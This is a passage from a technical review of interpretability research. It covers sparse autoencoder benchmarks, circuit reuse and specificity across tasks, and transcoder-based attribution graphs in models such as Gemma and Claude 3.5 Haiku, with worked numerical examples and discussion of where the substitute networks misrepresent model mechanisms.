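These rankings are only as good as the score. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, compared it with the truth on artificial activations made from 16,384 known features. With 10 features removed, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect one, whose features matched the true ones exactly. Over the trained SAEs, the score's rank correlation with one measure of true quality depended heavily on how many features the test removed:

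| Features removed | Correlation of SCR with true quality |
|---|---|
| 10 | +0.65 |
| 100 | −0.15 |
| 500 | −0.64 |

In Gemma-2-2B, with 10 features removed, the spurious correlation removal (SCR) score fell during training for two of four SAEs, which would suggest they were getting worse. The 2024 study found that scores rose with training on average. Chanin advises against using SCR to evaluate SAEs.

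The artificial data may differ from a language model's activations in ways that matter, and the training runs cover only one layer of one model. The audit also tests SCR as a way of ranking SAEs, so it doesn't overturn the result for the profession classifier. In SHIFT, a person inspects the circuit, and the number of features removed depends on what they find. SCR fixes that number in advance, and on the artificial data the choice of number alone determined whether better SAEs scored higher or lower.

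## Whether a circuit recurs across inputs and belongs to one task

Faithfulness, completeness and the effects of the classifier edits are all averaged over many inputs from a single task. A circuit can pass such tests even if most of its nodes are irrelevant to any particular input, or if the model needs the same nodes for everything else it does. Li and Subramani therefore also test whether a circuit is consistent and specific. A circuit is consistent if mostly the same nodes recur across examples of the task. It is specific if removing it hurts performance on its own task more than removing other tasks' circuits does.

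Li and Subramani used six tasks: two-digit addition, logical expressions, name completion, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and easy and hard science exam questions. They ran the tasks on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, the chat versions of both, and Qwen3-4B.

### Scoring reuse and specificity

The circuit for each of a task's 1,000 inputs consists of the 10 per cent of nodes with the highest attribution scores for that input. The task circuit consists of the nodes that appear in at least half of these circuits. The reuse score is the share of an input's circuit that belongs to the task circuit, averaged over the inputs.

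The table shows an invented task with four inputs and four nodes per input. Node A appears four times, B three times, C twice and the others once each, so the task circuit is A, B and C.

| Input | Its circuit | Share in the task circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | 3/4 |
| 2 | A, B, E, F | 2/4 |
| 3 | A, C, G, H | 2/4 |
| 4 | A, B, I, J | 2/4 |

The reuse score is the average of the last column, 0.56. If a node had to appear in every input's circuit, only A would qualify and the score would fall to 0.25.

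To test whether the recurring nodes matter, Li and Subramani set them to zero and measure accuracy on 200 other inputs. Removing any large set of nodes may damage a model, so they also ablate a control, a random set from outside the circuit with the same number of nodes of each type. The comparison gives

necessity = (accuracy without the control − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

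If the intact model is right 80 per cent of the time, and this falls to 70 per cent without the control and 30 per cent without the circuit, necessity is (70 − 30) / 80 = 0.5. For specificity, they ablate the other five tasks' circuits as well:

specificity gap = accuracy lost without the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost without another task's circuit

If performance on a task drops 50 points when its own circuit is removed and 48 points when another task's circuit is removed, the gap is only 2 points. The task's own circuit may be necessary, but we learn little from it about how the model does this task in particular.

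### Consistent components and specific neurons

The main search method is EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients). It multiplies the difference in a node's activation between two paired inputs by the gradient, averaged over points on the path from one input's embeddings to the other's. Li and Subramani repeated everything with RelP, the one-pass method that Arora and colleagues used for agreement. In the table, "components" are attention heads and whole MLPs, and "neurons" are the neurons inside the MLPs.

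| Nodes | Search method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of components are thus consistent but barely specific, and circuits of neurons are the reverse.

For components, much of this follows from how few there are. Gemma-2-2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLPs, so each input's circuit has about 24 nodes, and EAP-IG selects mostly MLPs. In the addition circuit, all 24 nodes are MLPs. Any two sets of 24 MLPs out of 26 share at least 22, so such circuits must be consistent across inputs and can hardly be specific to one task. They also leave only two MLPs for a control of the same type. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit contains all 28 MLPs and leaves none. The necessity scores for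 these circuits are therefore hard to trust.

High reuse isn't a sign of a well-developed mechanism either. Li and Subramani tracked component circuits through the training of OLMo-2-1B, a small research model. Reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, when accuracy on most of the tasks was still near chance, and then declined.

Neuron reuse is low partly because the circuits are large. In Gemma-2-2B, 10 per cent of the neurons inside the MLPs is about 24,000, whereas Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 for subject–verb agreement in a larger model. Most of the 24,000 probably have tiny effects, and their ranking could easily change from one input to the next. Reuse was also low in smaller circuits, but the smallest that Li and Subramani tried contained 1 per cent of the neurons, or about 2,400. The 200 most important neurons might recur much more often.

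The choice between zero and mean ablation makes little difference here. With EAP-IG, accuracy losses under the two kinds of ablation correlate at 0.97 for components and 0.86 for neurons. The average specificity gap for neurons rises from 29.4 to 36.1 points under mean ablation, so zero ablation did not exaggerate it. Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness scores depend heavily on such choices, but the two findings are compatible. A faithfulness test replaces almost the whole model, so the replacement values matter much more than in these tests, which replace only a small part of it.

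### Features in Gemma-2-2B

Li and Subramani describe their results for SAE features as preliminary. They used 26 Gemma Scope SAEs, one on the residual stream after each layer of Gemma-2-2B. Each SAE has about 16,000 features, for a total of 425,984. They kept each SAE's error at its value in the intact run, so the ablations remove only features.

Only features whose activation differs between the paired inputs get a score, which leaves about 10,700 to 31,100 features per input. An input's circuit is the top 10 per cent of these. The control is drawn from features that have a score on at least one training input. Many of these may be inactive on a given input, which would weaken the control.

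| Gemma-2-2B with EAP-IG | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Average reuse | 9.4% | 17.3% |
| Reuse on addition | 4% | 41% |
| Average size of a task circuit | 2,242 | 226 |
| Average specificity gap, as a share of baseline accuracy | 29.7% | 28.3% |

Features recur somewhat more often than neurons, but most of the difference comes from the addition task. On the other five tasks, the difference averages about 2 percentage points. Features and neurons both recur far less than components, whose reuse in this model is at least 91 per cent on every task.

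The feature circuits are a tenth of the size of the neuron circuits and about as necessary. This seems to favour features more than the agreement experiments did, where the two kinds of circuit were similar in size, though the cutoff alone makes feature circuits smaller. Ten per cent of the scored features is at most about 3,100, while 10 per cent of the neurons is about 24,000. A residual-stream feature can also combine the outputs of many earlier neurons, so a circuit should need fewer features than neurons.

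Ablating a task's own feature circuit removes all of the model's accuracy on addition and 55 to 72 per cent of it on the colour and science questions. Ablating another task's circuit removes 26 to 31 per cent on these four tasks, so even the task-specific circuits aren't separate modules. On logical expressions and name completion, ablating the task's own circuit does no more damage than ablating another task's, with any kind of node. Gemma was right on only 51 per cent of the logical expressions, which is about chance with two possible answers, so it had almost no accuracy above chance to lose.

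Unlike necessity, the specificity gap isn't corrected for circuit size. The neuron circuit for colour questions has 6,874 neurons, over five times the average for the other tasks, so some of its greater effect may be due to its size. The circuit for hard science questions is more convincing because it has only 173 neurons, against an average of 2,574 for the others, yet removing it harms performance on that task more than removing the others does.

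Wide SAEs tend to split features, which could make reuse look lower than it should. Li and Subramani checked this with SAEs of about 65,000 features on the three tasks with the highest reuse. Reuse stayed the same for colour questions and name completion and fell slightly for addition. Splitting beyond 16,000 features therefore has little effect on reuse, although narrower SAEs might still give higher reuse.

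### Noise or real variation

Attribution noise could explain much of the low reuse. In the five models, the average rank correlation between EAP-IG and RelP component rankings on the same input is only 0.36. We can measure the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of nodes they share by the number of distinct nodes across both. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task have an overlap of 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons. For two circuits of 24 components, 0.23 corresponds to about 9 shared components. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks have an overlap of 0.56, or about 17 shared components. The search method therefore affects which components are in a circuit more than the task does.

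In Gemma-2-2B, EAP-IG and RelP agree much more on the summary scores than on the circuits. Their scores correlate at 0.92 for reuse, 0.73 for necessity and 0.87 for the specificity gap. These correlations overstate the agreement because they pool components, neurons and features, and any method that found the large difference between components and the other two would get a high correlation. Tasks rank by reuse in almost the same order for neurons as for features, which is better evidence against pure noise and means that reuse must partly depend on the task.

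It's also possible that the model really uses different features for different inputs. The best evidence comes from name completion, where 256 features recur in at least half of the inputs, and ablating all of them leaves accuracy at 100 per cent. But ablating each input's own top 10 per cent of features lowers the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, dividing its probability by at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from input to input.

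That makes sense, since "Mary" and "John" presumably have different features. A circuit made only of recurring nodes would omit the part that produces the answer, even if the attribution was accurate. Agreement should be less affected because it has only two answers, singular and plural. But Marks and colleagues average effects over inputs, so their method doesn't show how often each feature recurs.

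### Many circuits for one mechanism

Two inputs might also have different circuits even though the model processes them the same way. If several sets of nodes are each enough for a task, small differences between inputs could determine which set a search returns. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

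Each input has five random words, a target word, ten other random words and then the first five again, and the model must repeat the target. Bayat Makou and colleagues drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and added a control condition with a natural mixture. They searched for circuits with ACDC, which removes a link between attention heads or MLPs if replacing the signal it carries with the signal from a corrupted input barely changes the model's output. They ran ACDC on three fresh datasets per condition and model, which gave 75 circuits.

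In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from the same word-frequency band had an average overlap of only 0.385, compared with 0.366 for two circuits from different bands. The difference between bands is real but much smaller than the variation between repeated searches. Someone who ran one search per band would see an overlap of about 0.37 and might well conclude that the model has separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

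Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether links found in only one band were specialised for it by adding them to the links that appeared in all five conditions. They measured transfer efficiency, which is the average accuracy gain on the other conditions divided by the gain on the links' own band. For example, if links found only with rare words raised accuracy by 30 points on rare words and by an average of 29 points on the other conditions, their transfer efficiency would be 97 per cent, and they wouldn't be specialised for rare words. The measured values ranged from 81 per cent in Pythia-70M to 97 per cent in Pythia-1.4B. Random sets of the same number of links improved accuracy by only 1 to 3 per cent, so the band-specific links contribute something. But only 1 to 2 per cent of the band-specific links appeared in all three searches for their band.

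The links shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99 per cent of the circuits' accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. Chen and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2, where most of a learned circuit was replaceable apart from a small core.

A failure to find specialisation could mean the tests are too weak. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation in six of them that the rules used different components. For these models, their method found differences in both circuits and behaviour. They also repeated the main tests on subject–verb agreement, varying the frequency of the subject. The circuits again differed and transferred broadly, and the links shared by most bands recovered nearly all the accuracy in all five models.

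The study also shows how lenient node-level tests can be. Accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points when the evaluation kept every outgoing link of each component in a circuit, rather than only the links the search had selected. The agreement scores of Marks and colleagues come from a test that is lenient in the same way.

These results do not show whether the same is true of SAE features, because Bayat Makou and colleagues did not test whether features within a component specialise. They say it is an open question whether feature circuits have as many alternatives. Their results also cast some doubt on EAP-IG as a search method. In the models above 160 million parameters, it recovered only 2 to 15 per cent of accuracy, compared with 79 to 99 per cent for ACDC at the same circuit sizes.

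The same kind of transfer test could distinguish the explanations for low reuse of features. It would take two inputs whose circuits overlap little and run each input with only the other's circuit intact. If the model still gave the right answers, the circuits would be interchangeable, and low reuse would not imply different mechanisms. For name completion, swapping circuits would probably fail when the names differ, so the useful comparison is between inputs with the same names.

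### Features for misleading sentences

*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) examines more directly whether features belong to one task. It studies garden-path sentences, which at first suggest the wrong structure. After "After the politician signed the bill", most readers expect a comma because they take the bill to be what the politician signed. If the next word is "was", the bill is instead the subject of a new clause. In a second type, the sentence may end after "The guitarist knew the song" or continue with "was too long".

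Hanna and Mueller searched for circuits in Pythia-70M with the SAEs and method of Marks and colleagues, using the probability of the punctuation mark minus that of "was" as the output measure. The circuit for the politician type has 65 features and a faithfulness of 3.48, and the one for the guitarist type has 155 features and a faithfulness of 0.20. Both scores are far from 1, and Hanna and Mueller accept that they have not described the full mechanism. A score close to 1 required many hundreds of features in Pythia and over 1,000 in Gemma-2-2B.

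Their evidence for the most influential features is better. Some seem to detect subjects, objects and the ends of clauses. In the politician sentences, Hanna and Mueller switched the subject features on and the object features off at the last noun, and moved the end of the clause to the verb. This reversed Pythia's preference for the comma. Doing the same to an equal number of random features had no effect. This is a stricter control than removing random features, because switching a feature on changes the model's activations even if the feature was inactive before. The test also depends on the labels, since swapping "subject" and "object" would reverse the predicted result.

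Many of the influential features respond to a single word, such as "the", rather than to grammar, and these words shouldn't favour either structure. Features for both structures were active on the same ambiguous sentences, so Pythia seems to represent both possibilities at once.

Hanna and Mueller then asked Gemma-2-2B questions about completed sentences. After "The boy fed the chicken smiled", for example, the right answer to "Did the boy feed the chicken?" is no, because someone fed the chicken to the boy. Gemma answered 83 per cent of the questions correctly for the guitarist type and 71 per cent for the politician type, while Pythia couldn't do the task. If Gemma relied on its earlier analysis of the sentence, the features that had predicted the next word should affect its answers too.

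The circuits for continuing the sentence and for answering the question hardly overlapped, by 0 per cent for the guitarist type and 0.2 per cent for the politician type. The most influential features in the question circuits mostly promoted "Yes" or "No", and some responded to phrases such as "Of course". Changing the subject and object features had little effect on the answers.

The overlap figures alone are weak evidence. The two searches used different output measures, and a search based on "Yes" minus "No" favours features that promote those words. Differences in circuit size also limit the overlap, which cannot exceed 10 per cent if one circuit has ten times as many features as the other. The intervention avoids both problems, so it is better evidence that the grammatical features play only a small part in answering the questions.

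In the agreement study, by contrast, the circuits for relative clauses and prepositional phrases shared over 85 per cent of their features. Together, the two studies suggest that related grammatical tasks can share features without those features being a general representation of the sentence that the model uses for every purpose. Marks and colleagues did not ablate the agreement features on an unrelated task, so how specific they are remains unknown.

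### Features from another training run

All these measures of reuse assume a fixed SAE, but retraining it from a different random starting point can produce different features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should routinely measure this difference. They pair each feature of one SAE with a feature of the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, ignoring sign, and use that average as the score. A score of 1 means that the two SAEs learned the same directions.

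For TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations, Song and colleagues report a consistency score of about 0.80 on language-model activations and conclude that good consistency is achievable. Higher scores went with more similar descriptions of the matched features. On artificial data with 16 known features in eight dimensions, TopK SAEs matched the true features with a score of 0.97, against 0.63 for standard SAEs. But these TopK SAEs had the right number of features and the right number active at a time, and neither number is known for a real model.

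This seems to conflict with *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, where SAEs with a penalty on the sum of activations were more stable. The best type may depend on the data and the size of the SAE. The 0.80 doesn't apply to the agreement circuits of Marks and colleagues, who did not use TopK SAEs.

An average similarity of 0.80 could mean that every feature has a fairly similar counterpart, or that four fifths have an exact one and the rest have none. In the second case, retraining the SAEs could leave a circuit almost unchanged or remove its most important nodes, depending on which features had no match. To check, one could train a second set of SAEs, search for the agreement circuit again, and ablate the features of the first circuit. If both circuits describe the same mechanism, the features in the second circuit that carry the subject's number should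 then lose most of their response to it.

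## Transcoder graphs and right outputs from wrong mechanisms

Marks and colleagues estimated the links in their feature circuits with gradients and never tested one by cutting it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the AI company Anthropic, removes the need to estimate. It replaces the model's MLPs with a simpler network in which one feature's influence on another is a product of known numbers. The paper then draws an attribution graph, a diagram of how the features contributed to one output on one prompt. The links in this graph are exact for the substitute network, but that network may reach the model's outputs by different steps than the model does.

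### A network that imitates the MLPs

A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, using only a few features at a time. An SAE is also sparse, but it reconstructs an activation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) uses transcoders to trace circuits through MLPs. An SAE feature before an MLP affects one after it through thousands of nonlinear neurons, so its effect depends on what else is active. A transcoder replaces those neurons with features that read and write through fixed weights.

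Imitating the computation may also produce better features. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares transcoders and SAEs on a network built so that its MLPs write in known directions. The transcoder's directions were clearly closer to the true ones, with an average cosine similarity of 0.709 against 0.465 for the SAE's. However, a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.709 still has a component perpendicular to the true direction about as large as its component along it.

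Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

predicted MLP output in layer *ℓ* = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ *w*ᵢ,ℓ

The sum covers all features that read at layer *ℓ* or earlier. The activation *a*ᵢ is zero unless the feature's input passes a learned threshold, and *w*ᵢ,ℓ is what feature *i* writes to layer *ℓ* per unit of activation. Training minimises

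squared error over all layers + *λ* × Σᵢ tanh(*c* × |*w*ᵢ| × *a*ᵢ)

Here |*w*ᵢ| is the length of the single vector formed by joining the vectors the feature writes to each layer. Tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty is close to a count of the active features.

A cross-layer transcoder needs fewer features because each feature can write to several layers, and models often repeat the same information from layer to layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph from per-layer transcoders contains a seven-step path made up entirely of "Copenhagen" features. The cross-layer transcoder replaces them with features in layer 1.

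The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model has 10 million features, of which 88 are active per token on average, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in 2024, has 30 million features, of which 235 are active per token, and an error of 21.7 per cent.

### Exact links in the substitute

Two nonlinear steps remain after the MLPs are gone, attention and normalisation. Ameisen and colleagues record the attention weights and the vector sizes on the prompt and then treat them as constants, much as RelP does in its backward pass. Everything between two features is now multiplication by constants and addition, so

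link = activation of the earlier feature × fixed weight between the two

The fixed weight sums all the paths from the earlier feature's output to the later feature's input, including paths through attention to another position.

For example, suppose a "plural noun" feature has an activation of 4 at "keys", and the fixed weight from it to a "plural verb" feature at the last word is 0.3. The link between them is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. If other features contribute 0.7 and an error node contributes −0.3, the "plural verb" feature receives 1.6, and it becomes active if its threshold is 1. The links into a feature always add up to its input, which gradient estimates do not guarantee.

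The error nodes hold the difference between the real MLP outputs and the predicted ones. They have outgoing links but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains them. The substitute reproduces every activation and logit of the model on that prompt when the errors are included and attention and normalisation are fixed. This is true however bad the transcoder is, as with the SAE equation.

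| | SAE circuit of Marks and colleagues | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|
| Features describe | activations | what the MLPs compute |
| Input | many contrastive pairs | one prompt |
| Links | estimated in the original model | calculated in the substitute |

Exact links in the substitute are still only hypotheses about the model. Suppose a model multiplies 2 by 3 to get 6, and a substitute adds 2 and 3 to get 5, with an error node of 1 making up the difference. The graph shows exact contributions of 2, 3 and 1, which add up to the right output. But if the first input doubles to 4, the model's output is 12, while the substitute's is 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. Ameisen and colleagues compare their substitute to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere. They use the term *mechanistic faithfulness* for agreement between the steps of the substitute and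 those of the model, which is a different property from the faithfulness score.

Fixing the attention weights also leaves part of the computation unexplained. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph links the earlier "Sally" to the output but doesn't show why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part. An attribution graph for subject–verb agreement could have the same problem, because it would omit any influence that the boundary features in Pythia's circuit have on the attention weights.

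The full graphs are also too large to read, since even a short prompt can produce millions of links. Ameisen and colleagues prune them by keeping the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output. This typically leaves one in ten nodes and about one in 500 links.

### How closely the substitute follows the model

One check is to run the substitute without error nodes and with attention working normally. For the 18-layer model, the largest cross-layer transcoder gave the same most likely next token as the model on about 50 per cent of test prompts. The share may be higher for ordinary text, because Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy prompts, keeping only those that the model got right with less than 80 per cent confidence. On the other half of the test prompts, the features alone lead to a different token, and the graph matches the model only because the error nodes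 add what the features miss.

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Graph completeness is the share of the input to the graph's nodes that comes from features or the prompt's tokens, weighted by how much each node affects the output. It is unrelated to the ablation score of the same name. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes. The table gives both scores for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model continues with "telephone".

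| Substitute | Graph completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The cross-layer and per-layer transcoders have almost the same completeness, so the large difference in their replacement scores probably comes from path length. If 80 per cent of the input at each step comes from features or tokens, a path of two steps keeps 0.8² = 0.64 of the influence and a path of four steps keeps 0.8⁴ = 0.41. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. Shorter paths are an advantage only if the model itself takes the short route; otherwise, the score is higher because the graph misrepresents the model's mechanism.

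*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports higher values for cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, with a completeness of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8. The models and prompts are different, so these figures don't show that the newer transcoders are better. Both scores compare the substitute's features with its own errors, and neither involves changing anything in the original model.

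Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs on the original model by ablating every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and recording how much the later features changed. The graphs' predicted influences had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. This is fairly good, but the predictions have no sign, so the correlation does not test whether one feature strengthens or weakens another. Part of the agreement is also automatic, because the researchers hold the MLP outputs in a range of layers at precomputed values during each experiment. With attention fixed too, a feature that reads within that range must respond to the direct change as the graph predicts, and only the indirect effects can differ from the prediction.

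A broader check is to make the same change in the model and in the substitute, holding the substitute's errors constant, and compare the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers. Larger transcoders did no better and showed signs of doing slightly worse. An attribution graph therefore seems to be a reasonable guide to a feature's effects in nearby layers but a poor guide to its effects many layers later. This matters because people usually want an explanation that runs from the prompt to the output.

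### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might identify the state as Texas and then find its capital, or it might have memorised a connection between Dallas and Austin.

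The graph contains both a route through Texas and direct links from "Dallas" to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues sorted the features by hand into groups with related meanings. On the route through Texas, the "Dallas" group activates a "Texas" group. Separately, the "capital" group activates a group that promotes the names of capitals. The "Texas" group and the capital-names group both lead to features that promote "Austin".

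They settled on the labels and groups before running any interventions. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened "Texas" but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model answered with the capitals of other states. Suppressing the "capital" group left "Texas" about the same but weakened the features for naming a capital. When they suppressed those features directly, the model continued with words that are not capitals.

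For the best test, Lindsey and colleagues made a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and found a group of "California" features in place of the "Texas" ones. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

This result is hard to explain if the Texas features are only a by-product of the word "Dallas". It also tests the labels, because someone who had mistaken the California features for "large cities" would not have predicted "Sacramento". But it doesn't measure how much the two-step route contributes when nobody intervenes. A strong enough intervention on the California features could overwhelm a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that normally contributes much to the answer. Swaps to places that are not US states sometimes needed a stronger intervention, which Lindsey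 and colleagues take as a sign that those features fit less naturally into the circuit.

In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) repeated the swap in Gemma-2-2B with a cross-layer transcoder of 2.5 million features. In layers 16 to 21, they multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original values.

| Next token | Before the swap | After the swap |
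|---|---|---|
| Austin | 44.1% | 8.7% |
| Sacramento | below the top five | 30.3% |

The result is clear, and it doesn't depend on one model or on transcoders, since Arora and colleagues found similar groups of neurons in Llama. But the settings are extreme. A transcoder feature is never negative in an ordinary run, so the model would not reach −4 times the feature's value by itself. Ameisen and colleagues report that they also often need negative multiples to change an output noticeably. They suspect their features capture only part of each mechanism, so setting them to zero leaves the rest of the mechanism working.

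The Dallas example is also a success chosen from many attempts. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the published cases capture only a small fraction of what the model does. In one case, they couldn't trace why the model refused a request for malicious software written in scrambled spelling, because almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes.

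Other researchers can now try such cases. Hanna and colleagues released open software that finds graphs, displays them and runs interventions for models of up to 14 billion parameters. It also runs in a browser through Neuronpedia. Their paper lists per-layer transcoders for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, but cross-layer transcoders only for Gemma-2-2B and a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Draye and colleagues supply open software for training more cross-layer transcoders. The one they trained for Llama-3.2-1B has 65,536 features in each of 16 layers and took 17 hours on eight GPUs. Their graphs also keep attention fixed.

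Hanna and colleagues include an example graph for Gemma-2-2B on "The keys on the cabinet", the agreement task again, but their interventions are on the Dallas prompt and a Spanish sentence. They also say that how to combine graphs for single prompts into an account of a whole task is an open question. Marks and colleagues attempt such an account with their circuits.

### A transcoder that memorises

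*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) constructs a case in which a transcoder predicts an MLP's output almost perfectly but computes it in the wrong way. The note is informal, and Olah asks readers to treat it as preliminary.

The "model" computes the absolute value of each coordinate of its input. ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so

|*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

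For *x* = −0.7, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.7. The training inputs are sparse vectors whose nonzero coordinates are random numbers between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on them learns the right features, one for the positive values of each coordinate and one for the negative values.

Olah then made about 5 per cent of the training inputs the same vector, *p* = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder learned an additional feature that recognises *p* and writes the whole answer at once, and the ordinary features for the first three coordinates shifted so that they were no longer active on *p*. The model does not treat *p* specially, so the transcoder had memorised something that the model had not.

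The sparsity penalty explains why, because the correct mechanism needs three active features on *p* and the memorised one needs only one. Saving two features on 5 per cent of the inputs lowers the average number of active features by 0.1. Memorisation became more likely as the product of repetition and penalty strength increased.

A simplified example with invented weights shows what can go wrong. It uses only the first three coordinates, and only inputs that are zero or positive, so the right output equals the input. The memorising feature is ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2), which writes its value to all three outputs. The ordinary feature for the first coordinate is ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂ − *x*₃), which writes only to the first output. The other two coordinates have matching features.

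| Input | Right output | Memorising feature | Ordinary features | Transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.6, 0, 0 | (0.6, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0, 0) |

If the training data contain only *p* and inputs with at most one nonzero coordinate, this transcoder has no error on them, but its output is completely wrong on (1, 1, 0), which is not among them.

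Olah's proposed remedy is to compare how the outputs respond to small changes. The Jacobian is the table of these responses, with one entry for each pair of an input and an output coordinate. Start at *p* and raise the first coordinate from 1 to 1.1. The model's output becomes (1.1, 1, 1), but the transcoder's becomes (1.1, 1.1, 1.1), because the memorising feature writes to all three coordinates. The two Jacobians at *p* are

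| | Response to *x*₁ | Response to *x*₂ | Response to *x*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First output, model | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First output, transcoder | 1 | 1 | 1 |

and likewise for the other two outputs. Six of the nine entries are wrong by 1, so the sum of squared differences is 6, even though the outputs at *p* are identical. Olah adds this sum to the training objective as a penalty. Calculating it in full would be expensive for a real MLP, but one can estimate it cheaply by comparing the responses to random small changes.

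In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorising feature, though the ordinary features remained slightly off. Olah doesn't present it as a finished solution. A transcoder could satisfy the penalty with features that have large weights but are barely active, which match the responses without contributing much to the output. A perfect match would also be undesirable in a real model with superposition. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also represent other things, the Jacobian contains one large component for the feature and nine small ones for the others, and a good explanation should leave out the nine small ones.

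*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) makes a similar comparison in real models, using six published transcoders for Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. In the late layers, the cosine similarity to the MLPs' Jacobians was 0.1 to 0.2 lower for the transcoders than for a sparse selection of the MLPs' own neurons. Almost all the transcoders' agreement with the MLPs came from features that correspond to single neurons. The other features explained only about 0.1, except in the last few layers. This gives little reason to assume that a transcoder has found the MLP's own steps where its features don't correspond to single neurons, though it doesn't show that those features memorise anything.

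### Skipping the middle step

Cross-layer transcoders can also misrepresent the model's mechanism, because a feature at an early layer can directly write a result that the model computes at a later layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that common sparsity penalties encourage this.

This happens because the training objective penalises the length |*w*ᵢ|. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to one layer has |*w*ᵢ| = 1. If it also writes a vector of length 1 to a second layer, |*w*ᵢ| is √(1² + 1²) = 1.41. The second write therefore adds 0.41, while a separate feature at the later layer would add 1. Because the tanh in the penalty levels off, the second write adds even less to the penalty when the feature is already strongly active. So if an early feature can predict what a later layer will compute, the objective favours having it write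 to that layer directly, whether or not the model itself uses an intermediate step.

The researchers tested this on a two-layer network with weights they had set by hand, so that its mechanism was not in doubt. Its four inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false, and it computes

(*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*)

where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. The first layer has four neurons, such as ReLU(*a* − *b* − 1), which is 1 if *a* is true and *b* is false and otherwise 0. The second layer adds up the four, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so its result is 1 only if both pairs differ.

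A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the four input combinations for which the final answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer. The transcoder's graph would therefore link the inputs directly to the answer, whereas in the real network the answer depends on the two XOR results. Per-layer transcoders, whose features cannot write to later layers, recovered both steps.

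For pretrained models, the evidence is indirect. In GPT-2 small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the influence on the output came from features in the first two layers when a cross-layer transcoder was used, but it was spread over all layers when per-layer transcoders were used. Skipping would produce this pattern, but so would a cross-layer transcoder working as intended, since one that represents repeated information only once will tend to represent it where it first appears.

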